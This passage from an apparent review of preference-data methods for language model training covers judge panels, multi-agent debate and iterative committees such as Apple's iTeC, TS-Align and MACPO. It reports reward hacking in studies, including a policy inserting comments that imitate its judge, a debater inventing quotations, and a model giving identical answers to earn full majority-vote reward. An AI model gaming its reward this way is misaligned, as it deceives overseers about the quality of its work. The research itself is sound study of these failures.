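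*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that better judges help. At Scale AI, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B against a single judge that checked responses to medical and science questions against a list of criteria. They used a separate panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 only to check the judge's decisions, not for training. They counted the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met but all three panel members rejected.

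| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b (stronger) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both. A common one was accepting a response that met only half of a two-part criterion. So judges of very different strength can be exploited in the same ways, even if the stronger one is exploited less often.

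The policy trained against the stronger judge also gave more complete responses, which the judge's criteria rewarded, but they were less accurate and less concise. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of judge errors in training, reports that judges given the criteria preferred the trained policy, while judges without them preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts. A panel would have the same problem if its members used the same criteria.

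### Why disagreement misses a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out which part of a panel's error training can exploit. Judge $j$'s error on a response is the gap between its score and the true quality, leaving aside any offset that is the same for all responses to a prompt. In the simplest case, this error has a part $c$ that all judges share and a part $u_j$ of the judge's own. As the previous section explained, averaging reduces only the separate parts. For $k$ judges whose own errors are independent and equally variable, the average disagreement (the variance of their scores for a response) is

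$$\frac{k-1}{k}\operatorname{Var}(u)$$

This formula omits the error that panel members share, so disagreement measures only the errors that averaging reduces anyway. The panel's mean score may therefore be very unreliable even when its members agree closely, or fairly accurate when they disagree widely.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal a bias that all the judges share. If every judge scores confident responses two points higher than others, either those responses are better or the judges share a bias, and the scores would be the same in either case. CARE, from the previous section, can tell the two apart only by making assumptions about hidden confounders.

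Their main result concerns a developer who samples $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest mean score. It assumes that the judges use a common scale, that their errors average zero over the policy's responses to a prompt, and that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. If $v$ is the variance of the mean's error (strictly, an upper bound that also covers its tails), the selected response's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

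$$\sqrt{2v\log N}$$

plus any offset that applies to the whole prompt. The selected response also falls short of the best one available by at most twice this amount, on average.

If four judges' errors each have variance 1 and correlation 0.5, then $v = 0.625$. The limit is 2.08 points with 32 candidates and 2.94 with 1,024. For 32 candidates, adding infinitely many judges with the same correlation would lower the limit only to 1.86, while keeping four judges but reducing the correlation to 0.25 would lower it to 1.74.

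These are upper limits, and they apply to a policy that keeps changing in response to the panel only if the assumptions still hold for its new responses. Monteiro Paes and colleagues have a related result for policies that fully optimise the RLHF objective. As an ensemble grows, the policy approaches the one that training on the members' shared average reward would produce, including the effects of any bias in that average.

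Afrin and Shihab tested all 31 combinations of five reward models on 120 GSM8K problems, with 32 answers to each from a very small model. The full panel picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than an average single member, and its scores overstated the quality of its picks less. The mean picked a correct answer for 10.0% of problems, the minimum and the disagreement penalty each did so for 10.8%, and CARE did so for 9.2%. None of the other rules was clearly different from the mean. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer, so every rule picked a wrong answer for most of the problems it could have gotten right. With so few correct answers available, the test could only have detected large differences between the rules.

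### Choosing panel members

The theory favours judges that are accurate and whose errors don't coincide. Frequent disagreement doesn't show that judges meet these criteria, since a judge that scores at random also disagrees with the others. Judges that make nearly the same errors should each get less weight. For example, if two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.9 and a third judge's errors are equally large but unrelated to theirs, the weights that minimise the variance of the combined error are about 26%, 26% and 49%.

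Results by type of error can show where adding another model to a panel would help. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reward models on pairs of responses in which one had a deliberate flaw. When the flaw was one type of fake authority, two models preferred the sound response only 34% and 44% of the time, but the other six did so 84% to 98% of the time, so a mixed panel could correct that weakness. When the flaw was one type of broken legal reasoning, all eight preferred the sound response only 46% to 79% of the time, so no selection from these models would be reliable.

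To measure the judges' errors, a developer needs an outside reference for quality. If that reference is another model, its mistakes look like an error that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab show that two references with independent errors would solve this, but such references are hard to find. Their two reference models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. For now, this way of choosing a panel works best where a program or an expert can check the answers.

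### From a one-off dataset to a live reward

A one-off dataset puts the least pressure on a panel, because the policy that will learn from the labels hasn't yet adapted to the judges. Having the panel pick the best of several candidates still involves some search. Under Afrin and Shihab's formula, increasing the number of candidates from four, as in UltraFeedback, to 30 raises the limit on overstatement by a little over half. DPO can also overoptimise the preferences in a fixed dataset, and *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) proposes using the lowest of several implicit rewards to prevent this. Even so, a panel's accuracy on similar responses is a fairly good guide to the quality of its labels.

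When the same panel relabels new responses in every round, the policy has already learned from the panel's earlier mistakes, so its new responses are more likely to contain whatever the judges overrate. A panel that was 90% accurate in the first round may be much less accurate in the third, and its members may agree more. Developers therefore need to recheck the panel each round by comparing its judgments of the latest policy's responses with human judgments or known answers. Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles help as much when developers regularly retrain the reward models on new human labels.

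A panel is under the most pressure when its scores serve as a live reward, because every update can exploit its current errors. Averaging several judges is still worthwhile if the budget allows, but it can't replace a KL penalty, some outside ground truth, or a separate evaluation used to stop training when true quality falls. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weaker judge, performance on the independent benchmark HealthBench peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, but the training reward did not reflect the decline. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tests another remedy, in which two copies of the policy argue before a weaker judge.

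It also matters which responses people check. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses a small number of expert labels to correct a judge before training begins. When the labelled responses came from the original model, the correction didn't prevent reward hacking, because the original model rarely writes the responses that the judge overrates. Labelling responses chosen to resemble what training might produce reduced reward hacking, both for clinical notes and in a test of sycophancy.

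## Preference data from debate between models

Debate lets models respond to one another's reasoning, unlike methods in which judges score responses separately. Researchers use the word for two procedures. In cooperative debate, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and a majority vote usually settles the result. In adversarial debate, models argue against each other and a judge picks the winner. Cooperative debate needs no judge, but it can only return the answer that most of the models settle on. Adversarial debate gives a model a reason to expose its opponent's mistakes, but the debaters can learn to fool the judge.

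### How a debate becomes preference pairs

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, describe a cooperative method that they first released in 2025, Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA). It needs no human labels or correct answers, and all the debaters are copies of the model in training:

1. Three copies each answer a question and write out their reasoning.
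2. Each copy reads the other two responses and writes a new one.
3. A program extracts the final answers from these new responses and finds the most common one.
4. Responses that reach the majority answer become chosen responses, and the others become rejected ones.
5. The model trains on the resulting pairs with DPO. The prompts include the earlier responses that the copies had read, so the model also learns to use other models' arguments.

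Suppose five copies of a model debate a problem from Samanta and colleagues. A car used 4 gallons over 100 miles, and its tank holds 12 gallons. How far can it go on a full tank? The correct answer is 300 miles. The copies' answers in this example are invented.

| Copy | First answer | Answer after reading the others | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 300 | Chosen |
| B | 300 | 300 | Chosen |
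| C | 1,200 | 300 | Chosen |
| D | 1,200 | 1,200 | Rejected |
| E | 400 | 400 | Rejected |

The first vote is a tie between 300 and 1,200, and the debate breaks it. Pairing each of the three chosen responses with each of the two rejected ones gives six pairs. If B had switched to 1,200 and C had kept its answer, the same steps would have produced six pairs that favour the wrong reasoning, and the error would not be visible in the data.

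The pairs are on-policy, and copies of one model write both the chosen and rejected responses, so the student can't learn to tell them apart by recognising which model wrote each.

### What MACA gains

Samanta and colleagues tested four small models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,500 training questions from each benchmark. They also tried three other ways to learn from the same debates. The first trains the model to imitate the majority-side responses. The second, the consensus reward, uses reinforcement learning and gives each new response a reward of 1 if it matches the debate's majority answer and 0 if it doesn't. The third is KTO, a relative of DPO that trains on individual, unpaired responses labelled good or bad. The table gives the four models' average accuracy when each answers alone.

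| Training method | MATH | GSM8K | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3 | 51.4 | 23.4 |
| Imitation | 23.8 | 48.1 | 23.4 |
| Consensus reward | 30.1 | 54.1 | 31.5 |
| KTO | 33.5 | 64.7 | 34.3 |
| DPO | 36.2 | 65.8 | 37.8 |

Imitation barely helped, and both methods that learn from rejected responses beat the consensus reward on average. Samanta and colleagues suggest that models learn more from comparing whole chains of reasoning than from a single reward for the final answer. Phi 4B was an exception. The consensus reward raised its MathQA score from 34.9 to 45.5, while DPO lowered it slightly. Training also improved the debates. With DPO, the majority answer of three Llama 8B copies on MATH went from 32.8% correct to 59.7%.

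The size of these gains depends heavily on a limit of 256 tokens per response. Untrained models often ran out of tokens or didn't put the answer in the required format, and both counted as mistakes. Qwen 2B scored 3.8% on CommonsenseQA before training, although guessing among the five options would give 20%. On GPQA, the model's reported gain of 16.3 points took it to about 17%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

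Doubling the response limit from 256 to 512 tokens raised the untrained Llama 3B from 32.0% to 60.8% on MATH, more than training had achieved at 256 tokens. At 512 tokens, training added 6.4 points on MATH and nothing on GSM8K. Samanta and colleagues attribute at least 69% of their gains to better reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Some of the improvement is real, though, because training still added 6 to 25 points in three combinations of model and benchmark when responses could run to 2,048 tokens.

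It is also unclear how much the debate itself adds. DPO on the majority answer after debate beat DPO on the majority of first answers in all eight comparisons, by an average of 10.9 points on MATH and 4.2 on GSM8K. But each debate used six responses per question, while each simple vote used three. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* cites an earlier finding that debate is no better for reasoning than a majority vote among the same number of responses, so a vote among six would have been a fairer baseline.

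### Training generators and critics separately

When a model trains repeatedly on its own majority answers, its responses become more alike, so later debates have fewer differing answers to draw on. Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, tried to prevent this by training several models on different data. They started with three generators and three critics, all copies of one model. The generators write the first answers. The critics then read summaries of the other responses and write updated answers. The method again treats the majority answer as correct.

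Each generator trains only on its own first answers that match the final majority, so the three generators can develop different ways of solving problems. Each critic trains on its own debates that end at the majority answer. Some of these debates begin with a different answer, to teach the critic to correct an answer, and others begin with the majority answer, to teach it to keep that answer. All the training is imitation, so the method discards losing responses that could have been used as the rejected responses in preference pairs.

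The next table gives accuracy on the easier three of MATH's five difficulty levels after one round of training on 500 problems.

| Method | GPT-3.5 | Phi-3 4B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One untrained model, no debate | 46.8 | 45.6 | 16.6 | 46.8 |
| Debate between untrained copies | 55.7 | 53.4 | 18.2 | 51.6 |
| Debate between copies of one trained model | 56.8 | 56.8 | 19.2 | 52.4 |
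| Debate between separately trained models | 60.6 | 58.8 | 22.5 | 57.4 |

Separate training adds 2 to 5 points over training a single model. With 500 test problems and standard errors of about 2 points, no single comparison is conclusive, though all four show a gain.

The difference grew over further rounds. After five rounds, Phi-3 had risen from 58.8% to 66.0% and Mistral from 22.5% to 28.2%, whereas the single-model version stopped improving after one round and then declined. The separately trained models' responses stayed about as varied by one measure and became more varied by another, while the single model's responses became much less varied. The multi-model version requires a developer to train and run six models instead of one, while MACA can produce a single improved model that answers alone.

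### When the majority is wrong

Models from different companies share many errors, and copies of one model are even less able to correct one another. By Condorcet's theorem, voting also lowers accuracy when a model is right less than half the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this case for questions with two possible answers. If each response is independent and has a 40% chance of being right, a majority vote is right 35% of the time with three responses and 32% with five.

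Training can then entrench the mistake. As *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, rewarding the popular wrong answer makes it more common, which gives it a larger majority in the next vote. The same paper found that wrong majorities become much more frequent as questions get harder. In a test of chart reading, *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) trained a model on its own majority answers. On kinds of chart where the majority was already wrong, the model repeated the wrong answer more consistently after training.

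Discussion doesn't reliably lead to the right answer either. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had panels of AI judges discuss factual questions. In panels of similar judges, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in a mistaken minority corrected theirs. The pattern reversed in diverse panels, which is a reason to run MACA with different models instead of copies of one model.

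MACA's use of DPO makes the problem worse in one respect. When every copy agrees, there is no rejected response, so all the pairs come from questions on which the copies still disagree after debating, where the majority is least reliable. *RESTRAIN* (2025) found that the majority's chance of being right falls almost linearly as its share of the votes shrinks. In a sample of MACA's debates, majority-side responses were right 68.0% of the time and minority-side responses 28.1%.

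The debate labels worked surprisingly well, given that almost a third of the majority-side responses were wrong. On MATH, the four models averaged 36.6% after DPO with debate labels and 34.4% after DPO with the correct answers. On GSM8K, the averages were 66.3% and 63.9%.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation, based on reinforcement learning with majority-vote rewards. Each update combines the changes suggested by a whole batch of questions, and a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. If the wrong labels push the model in unrelated directions, they largely cancel. For example, if a random share $\varepsilon$ of correct labels flips, the expected update becomes

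$$(1 - 2\varepsilon)\,G$$

where $G$ is the update from the correct labels. With 20% of the labels flipped, the update is 60% as large but points the same way. Wilson and colleagues then flipped the same share of labels by a common rule, penalising the longest correct responses and rewarding the shortest wrong ones. The cosine between the expected update and the correct one, which is 1 when they point the same way, fell to 0.29. At 31% it was −0.13, so training would have moved the model slightly away from the right answers.

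On mathematics problems, the majority's errors behaved like random flips and partly cancelled out. A shared mistake is therefore most harmful when it recurs across many questions, as a common misconception would. Even in mathematics, training on majority labels raised the accuracy of a 64-response majority vote on unseen problems only from 74.7% to 77.2% over a whole run, while training on correct labels raised it to 84.5%.

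Longer training on majority votes can also collapse completely. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw accuracy improve and then drop sharply as a model began giving the same final answer to whole batches of different questions. All its responses agreed, so it earned full reward. To prevent this, they leave the answer tokens out of the update, so that the reward can only change the reasoning.

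*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that taking the majority labels from a fixed earlier version of the model also keeps training stable. MACA does this within each round, which may be why Samanta and colleagues saw no collapse. But Wilson and colleagues found that labels from a frozen model, though nearly as accurate, delivered much less of the useful update. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding an answer only if it has a large share of the votes and a clear lead over the runner-up. This discards many doubtful labels but can't catch a mistake that nearly all the responses share.

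### Arguing before a judge

Adversarial debate adds a judge that doesn't take part in the debate. Google DeepMind researchers tested it as a training method in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, plays both sides. As "Alice" it solves a competition-style mathematics problem, and as "Bob" it criticises the solution. A frozen, weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is correct. If six votes favour Alice, Alice's reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. The researchers use the correct answers only for evaluation, not for training.

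In the baseline there is no Bob, and the judge sees only the solution. The researchers measured the judge's correctness by the Matthews correlation coefficient between its verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. On problems not used in training, the curves diverged:

| Measure | Baseline | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Keeps rising | Rises less |
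| Judge's correctness | Falls steadily | Stays stable for much longer |
| Accuracy | Peaks at 72.6%, then falls | Peaks at 74.7% and stays near its peak |

Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point difference in peak accuracy is small, and the statistics overstate its certainty because they treat several responses to the same problem as independent. The stability matters more, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

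The baseline policy learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Debate prevented this, though Bob learned some bad habits too, such as quibbling over the wording of a problem. Without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, so the main experiments capped critiques at 50 to 150 words. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply to Bob offset much of that weakness.

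This method stores no preference pairs because it uses the judge's votes directly as the reward during training. A developer could save solutions that survive criticism as chosen responses and the others as rejected ones, but might lose much of the benefit. In preliminary tests with a frozen critic, debate did no better than the baseline, which suggests that the critic must keep learning as the policy changes. Reward hacking also developed faster when the judge chose between two solutions, the usual format for preference labels, than when it judged one solution at a time.

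Debate also has to give the judge information it couldn't work out alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests this with models that are not trained to debate. It finds, according to the DeepMind paper, that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue over little-known facts about science and technology. Human judges, about half of whom began with a false belief about the topic, improved from 41.3% to 57.6% correct. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which was not a statistically significant decline. Larger panels of AI judges didn't significantly improve accuracy.

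### Values and open-ended requests

Nearly all this evidence comes from questions with a known answer, and cooperative debate depends on that format. A program can check whether two responses both end in 300, but two essays or pieces of advice rarely match exactly. A model would have to decide which responses agree, and that would reintroduce a judge with its own biases.

Questions of values may have no right answer for the majority to approximate. On such questions, MACA would mark the model's most common view as chosen and every other view as rejected. Zhang and colleagues found that models' responses already cover less than half of people's preferences, and training on these labels would probably narrow the range further.

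Errors are also less likely to cancel out on open-ended requests than they are in mathematics, where this cancellation protects majority labels. A wrong answer to one algebra problem usually has little to do with the next problem, but a judge that favors long or confident responses favors them on every prompt. Even on mathematics problems, Wilson and colleagues found that rewards with such general preferences pointed measurably away from the correct update.

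Adversarial debate looks more adaptable, because a critic can comment on any response. The DeepMind researchers hope to use it for summaries of long documents and open-ended research, but they warn that without an objective answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive or flattering arguments from sound ones. Debate seems most promising for the parts of an open-ended response that can be checked, such as whether a source exists or whether a claim contradicts the document. When the disagreement is about values, the verdict may show only which side argued better or which side the judge already favoured.

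## Repeating the cycle with a renewed committee

After training a policy on preference data, a developer can sample new responses from it, label them and train again. Most large developers now repeat this cycle. A renewed committee is one way to supply the responses, but there is more published evidence on the value of repeating the cycle than on the value of the committee.

### Why preference data goes stale

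Preference pairs record the mistakes that models made when they wrote the responses. Training removes some of those mistakes and can introduce others that rarely appear in the old pairs.

Suppose 1% of the original policy's responses end with an empty assurance that the answer is correct, and the reward model happens to overrate such endings. After training, 40% of responses end this way. In 1,000 pairs sampled from the original policy, only about 20 would compare a response that has the assurance with one that doesn't, so people would have had few chances to choose the response without it. In 1,000 pairs from the new policy, about 480 would make that comparison. A new round of labels therefore gives the reward model evidence about the responses it now scores.

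*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that new comparisons can reveal ranking errors that don't show up in fixed data, but that the policy still learns only from responses it can already produce.

The labeller also needs updating as the policy changes. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a labeller with half a billion parameters worked better on a fixed dataset than on new responses from the policy. The dataset's responses resembled those the labeller had trained on, but the policy's responses became less similar to them over time.

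*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four full rounds of RLHF, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model standing in for human labellers. The policy had 410 million parameters and was trained against reward models with 70 or 160 million. Each round added labelled pairs for 1,000 prompts. The reward models became harder to exploit from round to round, but in most versions of the procedure the gains shrank after the third round. All versions still showed a little overoptimisation after the fourth.

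Training each new reward model on the pairs from every round worked much better than using only the latest pairs or a fixed-size sample from all rounds. Restarting the policy from its supervised version each round was safer, because policies that continued from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. However, restarting loses some of the progress made in those rounds.

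Some reasons for working in rounds are practical. According to Interconnects' *A recipe for frontier model post-training* (2024), annotation companies deliver their data in batches, and several small training runs are less risky than one large run at the end. Meta collected preferences in five rounds for Llama 2 and six for Llama 3.1, and Nvidia used four for its Nemotron model.

### Apple's iterative teaching committee

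Apple (2024) described its version in the technical report on the first Apple Intelligence models, a model of about 3 billion parameters that runs on the phone and a larger one that runs on servers. Apple calls the method iTeC, for iterative teaching committee. Each round has five steps:

1. Apple assembles a "model committee" from its most promising recent models, together with the best models from earlier rounds. The recent ones come from supervised training, rejection sampling (imitating the responses that a reward model scores highest), DPO or its relative IPO, and reinforcement learning.
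2. The committee's members write responses to a batch of prompts.
3. People compare two responses to each prompt.
4. Apple updates its reward model with the new comparisons.
5. Apple trains a new set of models with all of these methods, and the best of them join the next committee.

The committee replaces only the single policy that would otherwise write the responses. As in InstructGPT, people still label the responses and a reward model learns from their choices. In Skywork-Reward-V2's rounds, by contrast, a panel of models supplies most of the labels.

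Apple gives little explanation for including earlier models. Wolf and colleagues considered sampling from all past models but rejected it as unnecessary, because a developer who keeps the old pairs already has comparisons of the old models' responses. But those pairs never compare an old model's response with a new one's. Such a comparison could reveal a skill that the new model has lost, which may be why Apple keeps its best earlier models on the committee.

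A pool of the 15 largest models produced almost no gain in Melikidze and colleagues' results, but this may not apply to a committee of only strong models in Apple's method. Melikidze and colleagues' pairs trained a policy directly and needed a large quality gap. Apple's comparisons also train a reward model, which will later have to rank good responses against one another and probably benefits from training on close cases.

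Apple designed the reward model's loss with close cases in mind. Annotators record whether the chosen response is significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better, and each level has a target probability $p_\ell$. If $d$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, the loss is

$$-\,p_\ell \log \sigma(d) \;-\; (1-p_\ell)\log \sigma(-d)$$

This is lowest when $\sigma(d) = p_\ell$, so each level corresponds to a particular gap between the two scores.

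| The chosen response is | Target probability $p_\ell$ | Score gap with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Better | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Negligibly better | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The standard loss corresponds to $p_\ell = 1$ and always falls as the gap widens, even when people could hardly tell the two responses apart. Annotators also grade each response separately for instruction following, length, truthfulness and harmlessness. The reward model learns to predict these grades too, and Apple found that this made its preference scores more accurate.

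### Choosing the best response to each prompt

Apple also uses the committee for what it calls committee distillation. Every member generates several responses to each prompt, the latest reward model picks the best one, and Apple trains a student model to imitate it. A simpler method would be to use the best overall model as the only teacher.

In this invented example, each number is the reward model's score for a member's best response.

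| Prompt | Rejection sampling model | DPO model | Reinforcement learning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve an algebra problem | 0.8 | 2.1 | **2.6** |
| Shorten an email to 50 words | **2.7** | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Solve a logic puzzle | 1.0 | **2.5** | 2.0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The reinforcement learning model has a slightly higher average score (2.20 against 2.17), so it would be the single teacher, and the student would learn from its mediocre email. Choosing separately for each prompt takes one response from each model, including the best email from the model with the lowest average, and raises the average score to 2.6.

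The selected responses' average score is at least as high as the best single model's, because each prompt's winner scores at least as high as that model's response. But their true quality can be lower. For example, if the reward model overrates the DPO model's solution to the logic puzzle by a point, the student imitates a solution that is worse than the reinforcement learning model's. This is a good reason to update the reward model first with human comparisons of the same committee's responses.

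The example follows a pattern Apple reports. Methods that use negative examples, such as DPO, IPO and reinforcement learning, were better at improving reasoning skills such as mathematics, while rejection sampling was more effective for instruction following and writing. Apple gives no figures for these differences, so it isn't clear how large they were or whether they held in every round.

Apple trained its final on-device model on more than a million responses selected from the committee. For larger models, Apple found that improving the data and the models over several rounds mattered much more than the amount of data, whereas small models improved greatly with more prompts. Interconnects complains that Apple misuses the word "distillation", which traditionally means training a student on a teacher's token probabilities, while Apple's student trains only on finished text.

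### No published test isolates the committee

Apple's evaluations compare its finished models with other companies' models. On 1,393 prompts, human graders preferred the on-device model to Microsoft's Phi-3-mini 47.7% of the time and preferred Phi-3-mini 28.1% of the time. The server model beat GPT-3.5 in 51.5% of comparisons and lost in 21.1%. These results reflect everything that went into the models, from the web data to the reinforcement learning algorithm.

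The controlled experiments in the appendices cover the pre-training recipe, the use of pruning and a larger teacher during pre-training, and the adapters that restore quality after compression. None compares a committee with a single response writer, or compares choosing a teacher for each prompt with using one teacher throughout. There are no scores by round either. In its summary of the work, Apple attributes a "significant improvement" in instruction following to the committee and the new reinforcement learning algorithm together.

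So there is no published evidence that the committee itself helped. A fair test would collect two equally large sets of human comparisons, one on responses from the committee and one on responses from the latest model alone, then train on each set in the same way.

The next generation of models kept much of the process around the committee. Apple (2025) still collects human preferences, trains a reward model on them and on separate grades for each response, and uses reinforcement learning that compares each response's reward with the average for the other responses to the same prompt. For mathematics and science problems, a program now checks the answer and supplies the reward in place of the reward model. Apple doesn't include a committee in its description of this post-training, so it may have dropped the committee or just not described it again.

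Apple also studied which prompts to include in the training set. Human graders disagreed on 20–30% of its preference data, usually where prompts were subjective, difficult or obscure. Apple trained a separate reward model to predict where preference labels would be consistent, and used it to select prompts. Compared with the previous text-only prompt set, the selected prompts raised human satisfaction by 1.3–2.0% across locales. Apple's published evidence for the committee is less specific.

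### TS-Align: a small labeller with a stronger one behind it

Human comparisons in every round are expensive, so other methods automate the labelling. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *TS-Align*, divide the work between two reward models of very different sizes:

1. The policy, Alpaca-7B, writes 16 responses to each of 30,000 prompts.
2. A small reward model, with about 370 million parameters, scores all 16 and picks the best and the worst.
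3. A teacher reward model with 13 billion parameters scores only those two and decides which becomes the chosen response.
4. The policy trains on the pairs with DPO, and the small reward model trains on the same pairs together with those from earlier rounds.

The table gives average win rates against the original Alpaca on seven test sets, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

| Who labels the policy's new responses | After round 1 | After round 2 |
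|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, choosing between two responses | 60.7 | 62.1 |
| Small reward model, never updated | 65.1 | 66.9 |
| TS-Align | 65.7 | 69.7 |
| Teacher alone, on all 16 responses | 67.6 | 72.1 |

DPO on 40,000 existing human-labelled pairs scored 60.4, lower than any of these methods after one round. Having the teacher check the small model's picks, as TS-Align does, barely helped in the first round but put TS-Align 2.8 points ahead of the small model alone in the second. The second round added 1.8 points with the small labeller alone and 4.5 with the teacher's checks, so its value depended a good deal on how the pairs were labelled.

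TS-Align saves less time than the difference in model size suggests. The small reward model processed 23 items a second and the teacher 15. If an item is one response, scoring everything with the teacher takes about 9 hours per round, compared with 7 for TS-Align, not counting the time to retrain the small model. That is a modest saving for a win rate 2.4 points lower. With a teacher as slow as GPT-3.5, which processed about one item every two seconds, the same division of work would cut scoring time from ten days to about a day and a half.

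The small reward model also picked up the teacher's weaknesses. On a harmlessness test, the teacher picked the response people considered less harmful only 39% of the time, worse than guessing. The small model's accuracy on this test fell from 57% to 55% after one round and 49% after two, while its accuracy on a helpfulness test rose from 57% to 65%. Zhang, Tang and colleagues also used the small model to train a different policy, based on Mistral 7B. The final version of the reward model led to a higher average win rate than the original (70.4 against 69.6) but a lower one on harmful prompts (60.4 against 65.9). Renewing a labeller keeps it suited to the policy's latest responses, but can spread a fault from one model to the next.

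### MACPO: weak teachers and a strong student

*MACPO* (Lyu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) updates the teachers as well as the student. Its setup imitates a future in which people must supervise models more capable than themselves. Three small models (Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B) teach Llama 2 70B. The teachers first learn from human-approved responses, and the student then learns to imitate the teachers' answers to other prompts.

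In each later round, the three teachers answer every prompt. The chosen response is the answer with the lowest perplexity under the student, meaning the one that best fits the student's own predictions. The rejected response comes from a copy of the student deliberately trained to behave badly. The teachers are trained in the same way, with the student's answers as the chosen responses and answers from bad copies of themselves as the rejected ones. No judge compares the two responses in a pair, and the bad copies stay the same throughout.

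The scores below are averages over three tests of helpfulness and harmlessness, measured by a separate reward model. In the self-rewarding method, the student scores its own responses.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 55.0 | 56.6 | 55.6 |
| MACPO | 59.5 | 67.4 | 67.9 |

A student that only imitated its weak teachers scored 49.4. Most of MACPO's improvement therefore came in the first two rounds, and the third added half a point. Human evaluators preferred MACPO's final student to the self-rewarding one by 80% to 11% on helpfulness prompts.

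Two variations provide some of the best evidence in this area for using several models and renewing them. With one weak teacher, the student began to worsen on all three tests after the second round, while with three teachers it kept improving. Freezing the teachers after their initial training also lowered the student's scores. Lyu and colleagues credit the variety of the teachers' responses, although three teachers also give the student more answers to choose from.

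A clear weakness of the method is that authorship predicts the label perfectly, because every chosen response comes from another model and every rejected one from a bad copy of the model in training. Choosing the answer with the lowest perplexity may reduce the difference in style, but it doesn't ensure that the answer is right, so a teacher that repeats an error the student already makes would score well.

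*SPARTA ALIGNMENT* (2025) also renews the judges. Two models from a pool answer a prompt, the others score both answers, and every model then trains on the resulting pairs with DPO. A model with a better reputation has more influence as a judge, and its reputation depends on how the other models score its answers. Without people or a fixed outside judge, a preference that most of the pool shares would be hard to correct.

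### Separating fresh responses from a better labeller

Scores that rise from round to round don't show that fresh responses caused the improvement, because each round also adds training and often new prompts. Methods that collect new responses also usually label them with a separate reward model, which ordinary DPO lacks.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tried to separate these effects. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on about 4,700 prompts, using a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to label the original pairs and evaluate the results. The iterative versions ran for three rounds, each with a different third of the prompts. In each round, the policy wrote eight new responses per prompt, and a labeller picked the best and worst.

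The labeller was either an ordinary reward model, trained on the original pairs, or the implicit reward from DPO's log ratios. No new gold labels entered after the start. The researchers also tested their own method, DP3O, which keeps the original responses but uses the reward model to soften their labels. If the reward model gives the chosen response a probability $\hat p$ of being better, the policy trains towards the target

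$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much weight the original label keeps. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\hat p = 0.7$, the target is 0.85 instead of 1.

| Responses | Source of the labels | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original labels (ordinary DPO) | 63.3 |
| Original | Original labels softened by the reward model (DP3O) | 68.0 |
| New each round | Implicit reward | 66.8 |
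| New each round | Reward model, winner and loser only | 72.7 |
| New each round | Reward model, with probabilities | 74.3 |

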